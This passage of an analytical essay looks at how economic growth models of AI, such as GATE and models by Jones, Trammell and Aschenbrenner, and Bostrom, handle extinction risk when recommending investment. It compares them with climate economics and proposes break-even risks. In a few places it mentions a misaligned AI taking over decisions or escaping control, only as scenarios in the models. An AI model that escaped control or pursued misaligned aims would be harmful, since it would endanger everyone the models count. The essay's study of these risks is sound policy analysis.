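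The answer would also depend on what else people could do to reduce the risk. Jones leaves out spending on safety, and notes that it may be best to delay AI for as long as the risk can still be reduced. His calculations would then apply only to the risk that remained.

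## Why models that include catastrophe still disagree about speed

Adding extinction to a growth model gives the planner a reason to hold back, but doesn't settle whether holding back is right. Some researchers who include it would build advanced AI only if it were almost perfectly safe. Others take AI development as given and ask how much to spend on safety, and a few find that faster progress improves humanity's chances. They disagree mainly about how the danger arises, what a delay would achieve, what safety costs and whose lives count. One very large difference in their results, however, comes from how much they value being alive.

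### How safe AI would have to be

Growiec and Prettner compare a future in which people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 per cent a year with one in which AI takes over all important decisions. If the AI shares human aims, consumption grows much faster. If it is misaligned, everyone dies at once. With growth of 30 per cent after a successful takeover, a discount rate of 3 per cent and η at 1.5, the planner accepts at most a 0.28 per cent risk of misalignment. Jones's planner, with a similar η, accepts a risk of about 11 per cent for growth of only 10 per cent.

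This gap has little to do with AI. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, below which people die. Their published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum, so somebody who spends $47,000 a year would find life worth living on anything above $1 a year. At η = 1.5, utility in their model cannot exceed 2, and this person is already at 1.99, so even unlimited wealth would add almost no utility.

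The table recalculates their results with a year of life worth six years' consumption, as in Jones's work on the United States.

| η | Value of a year of life implied by Growiec and Prettner | Risk their planner accepts | Risk accepted if a year of life is worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 years' consumption | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 years' consumption | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 years' consumption | 0.001% | 8% |

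When η is above 1, their advice to build such an AI only if it is almost completely safe depends mostly on where they set the minimum. They also treat growth rates as inputs, so their model can determine whether to build the AI but not how fast.

Their case for spending on safety is more robust. With log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the figure is still 80 per cent. The first years would be terrible, but in an economy growing at 30 per cent a year, the sacrifice would delay reaching each level of consumption by only about seven years. Even if the risk were only 1 per cent at the takeover and another 1 per cent fifty years later, the planner would give up a quarter of consumption to remove it. These figures are the most the planner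 would give up to remove the whole risk, and they don't show whether any amount of spending could do so.

### Danger from each year and from each advance

The best-developed argument for speed starts from danger that builds up over time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, revise the model that Aschenbrenner first published alone. In its simplest form, the hazard rate depends only on how advanced technology is. If A is the level of technology and δ(A) is the hazard rate at that level, the total hazard over all future time is

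∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

The speed of progress, dA/dt, is in the denominator of the formula for total hazard. If the world moves through every level of technology twice as fast, it spends half as long at each one, so the total hazard halves. This helps only if technology eventually becomes safe, because otherwise extinction is certain at any speed.

Stopping technological progress is also dangerous in this model. Suppose today's technology carries a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year, and further progress would raise that risk to 1 per cent a year for thirty years and then reduce it to zero. Continuing would bring a 26 per cent chance of extinction in total. The total risk from stopping would be lower for the first 300 years, but after that it would be higher and keep rising.

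A planner who discounts the future as GATE's does would still stop progress if it counted only whether people are alive. It gives a year three centuries from now less than a millionth of the weight of this year, so the safety that progress eventually brings comes too late to matter. It values stagnation at 20.6 discounted years of life and progress through the dangerous period at 18.0. Counting the higher consumption that progress brings could reverse this ranking.

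Some readers doubted that a pause would be so dangerous. In the online discussion *existential risk and economic growth*, one expected that if growth stopped for 1,000 years, the hazard would fall almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangerous technologies. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in effect that the existing ones would remain. If the world were returned to 1924 again and again, it would have to live through the twentieth century's nuclear stand-offs each time, and one would presumably end in disaster. Both could be right about AI, because halting it would prevent dangers that only more capable systems can pose but would do nothing about nuclear weapons.

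A commenter in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* pointed out that the height of the hazard's peak matters. If the hazard in the example peaked at 5 per cent instead of 1 per cent, there would be a 78 per cent chance of everyone dying during the crossing, and stopping would be safer for 1,500 years.

The argument also weakens if the danger is what Gan calls step hazard, which comes from each advance and is the same at any speed. If haste makes each advance more dangerous, speed adds to the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that acceleration has an ambiguous effect when danger depends on the rate of progress.

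Thorstad criticised Aschenbrenner's original model for tracing danger to consumption, arguing that technological growth was a more plausible source. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their revised model withstands this criticism, and its hazard does now rise with the level of technology. But if the danger comes from the pace of change, because safety tests and institutions can't keep up, their own analysis no longer favours speed in general. Thorstad also complained that people mostly assert that the present danger is temporary without defending the claim. The simple model assumes the danger is temporary, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner's defence of that assumption depends on how people respond to becoming richer.

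An even more serious limit is that the argument applies only when all technologies speed up together, including vaccines and other safeguards. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which dangerous technology grows as (1 + t)^k, where t is time, while safeguards reduce the hazard by a factor of (1 + t)² regardless of k. If k is 0.5, the total hazard over all time is 2 and humanity has a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever, but if k is 1.5, the total is infinite and the chance is zero.

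GATE's planner accelerates in this lopsided way, investing heavily in AI while productivity elsewhere stays constant. The case for faster general progress therefore doesn't apply to GATE's $25 trillion investment unless AI also speeds up safeguards against its own risks.

### Whether waiting teaches anything

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) is the main economic case for adopting AI slowly. As Jones summarises it, a planner may do best to delay a technology with large benefits and large costs if the costs are irreversible. Lashkari draws on the paper to criticise models in which the planner decides only once, at the start. He notes that people decide whether to adopt AI while they are still learning how likely a disaster is.

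In the earlier gamble, AI would permanently double the consumption of GATE's household, and a planner who has to decide once and for all accepts an extinction risk of up to 9 per cent. If five years of study would reveal for certain whether the AI is safe, the planner would adopt it immediately only at a risk below about 2 per cent. Waiting would forfeit about a fifth of the discounted gain, but it would let the planner avoid the catastrophe altogether.

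The planner waits only because a mistake would be permanent. If people could withdraw the AI at the first sign of harm, they could learn while enjoying the benefits. The advice also changes if the planner learns nothing during the five years. It would then lose a fifth of the gain and face the same risk at the end, so it would do better to go ahead at once whenever that risk is below 9 per cent.

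Much of the practical dispute about pausing AI is over which of these cases is closer to the truth. Researchers can study today's systems during a pause, and some of what they learn will probably apply to later ones. But a failure that appears only in much more capable systems may go undetected until somebody builds one.

A regulator may not know what developers' experiments will reveal. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the rule that performs best in the worst case across all possible learning processes. They find that this rule combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard limit on how much a developer may experiment. They compare the limit to regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products on a restricted scale. The limit would protect people from extinction only if none of the experiments it allowed could cause extinction.

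### Whether money can buy safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's second model, a planner can reduce the danger by giving up consumption. The hazard rate is

δ = d × A^α × x^β

where d is a constant, A is the most that people could consume with current technology, and x is the share of this that they actually consume. The rest goes on safety, either directly or through bans on risky but productive technologies. The exponents α and β set how strongly technology and consumption affect the danger, and β is the larger.

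If α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles when technology doubles and people keep consuming the same share. If they instead halve the share, they live as well as before and the hazard falls to half its old level. Whether they halve it depends on how much they still want to become richer. If extra consumption loses value quickly enough, the planner at first accepts more danger in return for growth, and later spends so much on safety that the hazard falls towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern that economists have proposed for pollution.

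Faster growth brings forward the time when people are rich and careful. Expected growth can also help, because a better future gives people more reason to protect it now. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is typically positive and may easily be high, so growth up to that rate does not conflict with survival.

Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Growiec and Prettner let danger rise with consumption in one scenario, but they reach the opposite advice. In that scenario, an AI with fixed aims already runs the economy and spends nothing on safety. The hazard keeps growing, extinction is eventually certain, and a planner with η at 1.5 would practically never hand over control. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a careful planner stays in charge while the economy grows.

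Real decision-makers may resemble neither. A contributor to another discussion of the original paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, argued that fear of falling behind or being conquered can drive states to develop dangerous technology however rich they are. In the original draft, Aschenbrenner also found that a catastrophe may be unavoidable in the long run if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and the returns to research shrink quickly.

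In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones asks how much safety to buy. His planner takes the development of AI as given and chooses only what share of income to spend on safety over the next ten years. The probability of extinction at the end of that time is

δ(s) = (1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × e^(−as)

Here s is the share of GDP spent on safety, δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending could remove, and a is the effectiveness of spending. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 per cent and spending could remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it.

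Jones calculated that the planner should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for ten years to reduce the risk. He then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent and was at least 1 per cent in about two thirds of the runs. In the remaining third, it was nearly always zero, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. Jones gives no weight to future generations in any of these calculations.

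The figures in this March 2025 draft seem too high for its own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 1.6 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent. Jones values an average American's remaining life after those ten years at about 120 years' income, so cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth only 0.4 years' income. The draft appears to measure spending against ten years' income but the value of life against one year's, which gives survival ten times too much weight.

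When both are in the same units, the planner in the main case spends nothing on safety. Spending becomes worthwhile once the risk exceeds roughly 2.4 per cent, and at a risk of 5 per cent, the planner spends about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

Jones also has a simpler argument that avoids this problem. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. In an interview with his university's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026), he said the right amount to spend was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

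He may well be right, because the first safety projects could achieve much more than his formula assumes. If we count only 340 million Americans, a $1 billion programme would pay for itself by reducing the risk of extinction by 0.00003 percentage points. That reduction is about two and a half times the effect in Jones's main case, and nobody has measured what such a programme would achieve.

### Whose lives count

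Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when it would be best to develop AI far more capable than humans, considering only the interests of people alive today. Without great advances in medicine, all of them will die anyway. He therefore likens developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

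Suppose the average person has forty years left to live, and superintelligence would extend this to 1,000 years if it did not kill everyone. Launching it raises the average remaining lifespan as long as the risk of extinction is below 96 per cent. This comparison values the thousandth year as much as the first. Bostrom's fuller models allow later years to be worth less, and include discounting, quality of life and progress in safety. He still finds that a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. If the worst-off people count for more, the best launch date is earlier.

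He does recommend waiting in some cases, however. About 0.7 per cent of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence could save all of them, another year of safety work would benefit people now alive only if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. A risk of 20 per cent that falls by a tenth each year would justify waiting about ten years, but if the risk started at 5 per cent, the first year would remove only half a percentage point, so no delay would be justified.

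In many of the settings Bostrom considers, the best course is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in his abstract, which the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). Such a pause makes sense if researchers can learn more about safety from a nearly finished system than from its weaker predecessors.

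Someone who gives future generations equal weight would wait in both examples, and would keep waiting as long as delay made extinction less likely overall. In a note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to analyse this view too but left it out for length. He stresses that anyone looking for the best date overall must also consider factors the paper does not cover. Even people who count only existing lives may want more than extra years for themselves, since many care about their children and would hate to see the world end.

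In *full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The willingness to accept high risks depends heavily on AI lengthening lives, as it does in Jones's calculations.

Shulman and Thornley's case for preventing catastrophes, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, does not depend on future generations either. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on prevention. Weighing the whole long-term future, by contrast, could justify extreme sacrifices by people today, which a democratic government could not adopt as policy. Their conclusion is compatible with Bostrom's, though it sounds like the opposite, because he is mainly concerned with when to launch superintelligence and they are concerned with how much to spend on prevention. A government could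 accept both arguments, pay for a large safety programme and still want superintelligence soon.

### How much AI and how much safety

If catastrophe were possible, GATE's planner would have to decide both how much to spend on AI and how to divide that money between capability and safety, and each decision would depend on the other.

In the simplified calculation for GATE's household, an extra 1 per cent risk of immediate extinction outweighed the benefit of full automation a year sooner, because the risk lowers utility by 1.38 units and the earlier automation adds only 0.89. Suppose that spending a further 1 per cent of GWP on safety for one year would halve the added risk. The loss from the risk would then be 0.69 units and the loss from the safety spending about 0.01, leaving a gain of 0.19 before subtracting the cost of the investment itself. The planner might then accept a faster path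 that it was right to reject without the safety spending.

Safety spending can also be worthwhile without any acceleration. If the world already faced a 2 per cent risk of immediate extinction and the same money could halve it, the household would gain about 1.4 units, which is more than it gains from having automation a year sooner.

A planner worried about catastrophe might therefore spend more on AI in total than one who ignored it. For example, the planner could cut capability spending by $200 billion and add $400 billion for safety, which would slow progress but increase the total budget. Anyone who looked only at the total would wrongly conclude that the planner had chosen to speed up.

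Safety's share appears to be very small. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that the world spent around $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and another that about 400 people were working on alignment in 2022. Both numbers have surely grown since, but 1 per cent of the $725 billion that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to invest in 2026 would be $7.25 billion, 145 times the 2020 figure. Moving that much from capability to safety would hardly affect the pace of AI.

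Spending on safety may be hard to separate from spending on AI development. Lashkari says that most proposals for reducing the danger would also affect how AI develops. For example, a rule requiring long tests before release is meant to reduce the danger but would also delay releases. He also puts current AI investment at about 1 per cent of US GDP, roughly the same share that Jones recommends spending on safety. Jones asks whether governments should tax AI chips and spend the revenue on safety research, which would both slow development and shift spending toward safety.

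Better safety methods can also lead developers to take more risks. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who want to survive should be willing to gamble more. He warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always make the world safer. For example, a company that will launch a system only if the risk of extinction is below 5 per cent would hold back one with a risk of 8 per cent. If a new safety method halved that risk, the company would launch, and the world would face a 4 per cent risk it would otherwise have avoided.

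## The defence of stating risks separately

Growiec and Prettner's planner would accept a 0.28 per cent risk of extinction, while Jones's planner, with almost the same η, would accept about 11 per cent. Given this gap, a modeller could reasonably leave catastrophe out of a growth model, publish results that assume none happens, and let readers weigh the danger themselves. The four main arguments for this practice justify growth projections much better than they justify advice on how much to invest.

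### Why GATE leaves catastrophe out

*GATE* gives no reason for omitting catastrophe, and neither do Epoch AI's documentation or Potlogea and Ho. Readers can only infer one from how the developers handled other omissions.

The developers may have left out worlds that end in extinction because those worlds fall outside the question they were studying. The best clue is the uncertainty setting, in which users must include one course that ends in full automation. The paper explains this requirement by its main focus, the economic effects of the transition to AGI. Worlds in which automation stalls also fall outside that question.

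Lack of data is another likely reason. The developers chose not to separate physical tasks from mental ones, partly because nobody has good measurements for robotics and doing so would have been "highly speculative". An equation for the chance of extinction would be more speculative still. The developers may also have wanted to avoid steering the results, since a modeller who could choose the hazard rate could produce almost any optimum. Steering the results was one of Potlogea and Ho's worries about adding obstacles to growth.

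These explanations are inferences, and the developers may have had other reasons.

### Answering one question at a time

Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone. In *On Not Feeling the AGI*, he still treats GATE's growth rates as the answer to a separate question, of the form "if X happens, what is Y?" He says that beliefs about extinction, among others, often make people doubt forecasts of rapid growth but are irrelevant to whether AI could produce it.

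Keeping the questions separate can show where people disagree. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange between Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster. Ball expected AI to add 1.5 to 2.5 per cent a year to GDP growth for about twenty years, and did not believe in growth of 10 per cent. Kokotajlo asked whether Ball thought an AI better than the best humans at everything would be unable to produce such growth, or whether he thought no such AI would exist. Ball said no such AI would exist. He expected AI to remain worse than people at giving massages, tasting food and running for president, among other things.

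Their dispute was therefore mainly about what AI will be able to do, and they found this out in two messages. If each had given a single growth forecast that included the chance of extinction, a low number could have reflected either doubt about AI's abilities or a high estimate of extinction risk.

Separation also makes it easier to find errors in the growth equations. A commenter on the same post objected that all the tasks in GATE contribute to a single consumer good. People actually want many different things, and AI will make some of them much cheaper than others. The commenter quoted an example from the growth economist Dietrich Vollrath in which productivity grows by 50 per cent in one product and 10 per cent in another. If people spend equally on both, overall productivity grows by 30 per cent. But people want only a limited amount of the first product, so its share of spending falls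 as it gets cheaper. When that share reaches a tenth, overall growth is 14 per cent.

The GATE paper lists this kind of bottleneck among the features its developers may add. The merit of the criticism does not depend on whether the risk of extinction is zero or 50 per cent, so economists can investigate it without agreeing on that risk.

### The problem of false precision

Without measurements that link AI investment to extinction, a modeller would have to invent both the size of the effect and its shape.

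The assumed size of the extra risk can decide the recommendation by itself. In the simplified calculation for GATE's household, getting full automation a year sooner was worth an extra extinction risk of at most 0.64 per cent. A modeller will therefore recommend hurrying if they assume it adds 0.2 per cent, but reject it if they assume 2 per cent. Experts could easily differ by more than this factor of ten. That one guess would then influence the recommendation much more than everything GATE's developers learned about chips and algorithms.

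The recommended investment also depends on how risk rises with spending. Suppose two modellers agree that investing $25 trillion would add one percentage point of risk. One spreads the risk evenly over every dollar, while the other attributes it all to the last $5 trillion, which pays for the largest training runs. Investing the first $20 trillion would then add 0.8 percentage points of risk in the first model and none in the second. A reader who saw only the two recommended amounts might wrongly attribute the difference to economic theory.

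The problem of false precision is a strong argument against adding a single hazard equation to GATE and presenting the new optimum as more accurate. It is also an argument against presenting the old optimum as advice, because if nobody can say how investment changes humanity's chance of survival, nobody can say how much investment is best for humanity. A modeller concerned about false precision could still publish how output responds to a given amount of investment, as Benzell's proposal for GATE would have allowed.

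### Leaving the adjustment to readers

People disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe, so most readers would think a model with a built-in risk of 5 per cent was wrong. If the modeller leaves the risk out, readers can apply their own estimates and change them when new evidence arrives, without waiting for somebody to rebuild the model.

A determined user can do this with GATE. The interactive version can save several runs, compare them side by side and export the path of consumption for each. In an afternoon, someone who can use a spreadsheet could run the model with and without a cap on training, convert each path into lifetime utility, add a value for being alive, and multiply each total by their own estimate of the chance of survival.

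A reader who sees only the $25 trillion figure cannot weigh the household's gains against the risk. They need to know how much worse off the household would be with $15 trillion or $5 trillion, because a small loss might be worth accepting for a small reduction in risk. They also need to judge how risk changes between those amounts, which they cannot work out from an estimate of the total risk.

### Lessons from an unrealistic world

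In the online discussion of GATE, one participant replied to the commenter who saw little point in the work. The participant argued that thinking through a hypothetical future that we understand better improves our grasp of mechanisms that also work outside it. They compared this to exploratory engineering, in which people design machines that nobody can build yet, and perhaps never will, to learn what is possible.

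Scientists work this way all the time. *Models, Fictions, and Conditionals* (2020) describes how they study frictionless planes, infinite populations and perfectly rational agents to understand real systems, though none of these is known to exist. Many scientific tools give understandable results only when applied to a simplified version of the system.

Many of GATE's results hold whether or not AI risks catastrophe. Either way, chips would become more expensive during a rush to build them, and partial automation would raise output. People who worry about catastrophe can use these results too. For example, if growth can exceed 20 per cent a year when AI does only 30 per cent of tasks, governments might have to regulate AI in an economy that is already changing extremely fast.

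A lesson from a simplified model carries over only if it doesn't rely on the feature that the modeller removed. A student can use a frictionless plane to learn how gravity accelerates a sledge, but not to work out how steep a slope the sledge can rest on. The best speed of AI development similarly depends on how speed affects the chance of survival, which these models leave out.

### When the ranking survives

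The defence is strongest when the risk is the same whatever people choose. If p(x) is the risk of immediate extinction on path x and V(x) is the path's value to survivors, the planner again looks for the highest value of

(1 − p(x)) × V(x)

If p is the same for every path, it reduces all the values by the same proportion, so the path that was best without the risk is still best with it.

The table compares the value of two policies for GATE's household, assuming a year of life is worth six years' consumption. The slow policy brings full automation in ten years and the fast policy in nine, after which consumption grows by 20 per cent a year under both. Values are in units of discounted utility and ignore the cost of the extra investment.

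| Risk of extinction | Slow policy | Fast policy | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 137.3 | 138.2 | Fast |
| 5% on both | 130.5 | 131.3 | Fast |
| 30% on both | 96.1 | 96.8 | Fast |
| 5% slow, 6% fast | 130.5 | 129.9 | Slow |
| 1% slow, 2% fast | 136.0 | 135.5 | Slow |

The fast policy remains better even at a 30 per cent risk, provided that slowing down would not reduce that risk. In the last row both policies are far safer, but the slow policy ranks higher because the fast one adds one percentage point of risk. Whether GATE's ranking is safe to use therefore depends on how much the risk differs between the options, not on how large it is overall.

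A risk that builds up over many years can still change the ranking in close cases, even if no policy can affect it. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent risk spread over twenty years, the household would pay $41 trillion to get automation a year sooner if there were no risk, but not with the risk. Such cases should be rare, and leaving out a constant danger will usually do little harm.

Some policy questions come close to meeting the condition. For example, a government could use a growth model without catastrophe to compare two ways of supporting people who lose their jobs to AI. Neither is likely to affect the chance of extinction much, so the results would need little correction. A cap on training runs is very different, because reducing the danger may be its whole purpose.

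### Who takes the second step

Separation can also work when the options differ in risk, as long as somebody puts the two halves together before making a decision.

Epoch AI's announcement of GATE, which Mowshowitz quotes, suggested that a central bank that took AI seriously would build such a model. Central banks assess the risk of disasters separately from their ordinary forecasts. At the Bank of England, one committee sets interest rates using forecasts for growth and inflation. Another uses stress tests to check whether banks would survive a severe recession, and can make them hold more capital. The growth forecast does not need to include a banking collapse because people with legal powers are responsible for preventing one.

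GATE's users have no such second committee. The announcement named three important limitations: the model leaves out regulatory obstacles, it leaves out innovation outside AI, and it is sensitive to uncertain parameters. Someone who read only that list would not learn that there was a second step. Potlogea and Ho mention the second step but do not explain how to take it.

Epoch AI could fairly answer that a research organisation cannot be responsible for every use of its work. Readers of an economic model also know that it leaves things out. But this defence is weaker when the modeller moves from projecting growth to saying that current investment looks too low, because that judgement depends on the risk of catastrophe as well as the gains from growth.

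### What happened in climate economics

Climate economists have argued for decades about how to treat catastrophe in models used to recommend policy. William Nordhaus developed the best-known of these models, DICE, in the early 1990s. It balances the cost of cutting emissions against the damage from warming, and the usual advice was a carbon tax that starts low and rises gradually. In *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (2017), Nordhaus estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2015 did $31 of harm, and that the harm per tonne would grow by about 3 per cent a year until 2050.

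Damage in that version of DICE rises smoothly with temperature, from 2.1 per cent of world income at 3°C of warming to 8.5 per cent at 6°C. In earlier work, Nordhaus included an allowance for catastrophe based on a survey of experts. But a catastrophe differs from gradual damage because it may be sudden and irreversible, and adding an average allowance to a smooth curve removes that difference.

Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that very unlikely outcomes could dominate the calculation. GATE's utility function illustrates this. A fall in consumption to a tenth of today's level lowers the household's utility by 4.0 units a year, a fall to a hundredth lowers it by 15.4, and a fall to a thousandth lowers it by 47.5. The loss more than triples with each step. If each step were half as likely as the one before, the expected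 loss would grow without limit as the modeller included worse outcomes, but if each were a tenth as likely, it would stay finite. Nobody has enough data on such rare events to know which is closer to the truth.

Weitzman's argument implied that the carbon price depends heavily on how the modeller limits the worst case, but it did not produce a new price. He suggested basing the limit on the value people place on their lives. Nordhaus replied that the result holds only under special conditions, with very high chances of extreme outcomes and strong aversion to risk.

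Robert Pindyck's position was closer to the defence of stating risks separately. His *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013) argued that the equations for climate damage had no real basis in theory or data, and that the models created a false impression of knowledge and precision. It also complained that one could learn almost nothing from them about catastrophe, which he considered the main reason to act.

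But Pindyck wanted economists to estimate catastrophe roughly and openly, without a complicated model, rather than leave it to their readers. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019), he asked experts how likely climate change was to cause very large losses of GDP and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent them. Their answers implied a cost of $200 or more per tonne. When he removed outliers and focused on the experts most confident in their answers, the figure was $80 to $100, still well above the figures the US government was using.

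Other economists have added catastrophe to the models. In *Stochastic integrated assessment of climate tipping points indicates the need for strict climate policy* (2015), Thomas Lontzek, Yongyang Cai and colleagues added to DICE an irreversible change in the climate that becomes more likely as temperatures rise. This raised the optimal carbon tax by about 50 per cent under cautious assumptions, and more than tripled it when the change was fast and very damaging. In *Risk of multiple interacting tipping points should encourage rapid CO2 emission reduction* (2016), Cai, Lenton and Lontzek included several tipping points that can trigger one another, which raised the social cost of carbon from $15 to $116 per tonne of CO2.

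Simon Dietz and colleagues (2021) found a much smaller effect in *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system*. They combined published models of eight tipping points, which together raised the cost of carbon by about 25 per cent. They also estimated about a one-in-ten chance that tipping points would more than double it.

This range, from an increase of 25 per cent to almost eight times the original figure, supports the concern about false precision. But all three calculations moved the recommendation in the same direction. Economists also learned from them which assumptions mattered, such as whether one tipping point makes another more likely. They could not have learned this from a model that left out tipping points, even with a note saying that they exist.

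The US government's experience suggests that readers may not adjust much for a risk that is stated separately. In 2010, a group of federal agencies published four estimates of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted that year. Three of them, $5, $21 and $35, were averages at different discount rates. The fourth, $65, represented unusually severe damage. The group advised officials to consider the full range, but it also called $21 the central value, and agencies usually relied on that figure for their headline results.

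### Where the comparison with AI fails

DICE always subtracted the ordinary damage caused by warming from economic output, so economists were arguing about how to add extreme damage to a model that already included some damage. GATE is more like DICE with all the damage set to zero. The best carbon tax in that version of DICE would also be zero, and no climate economist would have offered that result as policy advice.

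Climate modellers also had physics to build on. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change estimated in 2021 that each 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C. The damage from that warming is uncertain, but the link between emissions and warming rests on measurements. Nobody can say how much closer to catastrophe another trillion dollars of data centres would bring the world, so false precision is a more serious problem for AI models than it was for climate models.

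A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so one price can cover all emissions. But the danger from a dollar of AI investment depends on what it buys. Chips used for weather forecasting probably add nothing to the risk of extinction, but the same chips could help train a system that escapes control. A uniform tax on AI investment would therefore be too high for most uses and too low for the few that are dangerous.

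The comparison is harder still because the timescales differ. Most climate tipping points would cause damage over decades or centuries, and governments could change their policies along the way. The extinction in Jones's model happens at once, so nobody would be left to learn from it. This is a reason to address the danger before the evidence is good, but it also means the evidence will probably be worse than it ever was for the climate.

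### Reporting the optimum and the risk together

A modeller can give readers more information without claiming to know the probability of catastrophe. The simplest way is to publish a break-even risk next to the optimal investment. For GATE, Epoch AI could run the model once with optimal investment and once with investment held at its actual level, then calculate how much extra extinction risk would cancel the gain from investing optimally.

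If the planner's investment brought full automation in five years instead of ten, the gain in the simplified calculation would be about 4.9 units of utility before subtracting the cost of the investment. The break-even risk would then be about 3.5 per cent if a year of life is worth six years' consumption, and 7.4 per cent if it is worth 2.2. Potlogea and Ho could have added a sentence to their post saying that the case for investing $25 trillion holds only if the acceleration adds less than the break-even risk. Readers could then judge the case by their own estimate of the added risk, whether that is 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent.

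GATE could also include a setting for harm. In his review for Epoch AI, Ben Golub noted that the taxes and subsidies he wanted to add to the model could have large effects on timelines. One of them could be a tax equal to the expected harm from each additional dollar. It would be a counterpart to the R&D wedge and would represent the danger developers impose on everyone else.

The household's whole future is worth about 138 years of today's world consumption, or roughly $11,000 trillion at $80 trillion a year. If each additional trillion dollars of AI investment raised the risk of extinction by 0.001 percentage points, the expected harm would be $110 billion, so the tax on that investment should be 11 per cent. GATE's planner would probably invest almost as much as before, because it is willing to pay several times the normal price for chips. If the added risk were ten times as large, the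 tax would be 110 per cent and would more than double the price.

The tax would have to apply to chips, because taxing research alone hardly changes investment in the first year. The modeller would also have to subtract the harm from the household's utility.

The most informative option is to show the results for a range of risks. The gains in the next table are invented, but GATE could calculate real ones. As in the earlier calculation, each percentage point of extinction risk subtracts 1.38 units from the household's gain. The last three columns show the net gain if every $10 trillion of investment adds 0.1, 0.3 or 1 percentage point to the risk.

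| AI investment | Gain without risk | 0.1 points per $10 trillion | 0.3 points | 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.79 | 1.31 |
| $15 trillion | 2.80 | 2.59 | 2.18 | 0.73 |
| $25 trillion | 3.00 | 2.66 | 1.97 | −0.45 |

The best amount to invest is $25 trillion at the lowest of the table's three risks, $15 trillion at the middle one and $5 trillion at the highest. Compared with the best choice, investing $5 trillion when the risk is lowest loses 0.73 units, and investing $25 trillion when it is highest loses 1.76. A cautious reader who could not decide which risk is right might choose $15 trillion, which is never the worst of the three amounts.

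Epoch AI could add such a range to GATE's interactive version as preset scenarios, including steady and sudden increases in risk. If zero risk remained the default, Epoch AI's published results would not change. A user testing a cap on training runs could then find the level of risk at which the cap becomes the better policy.
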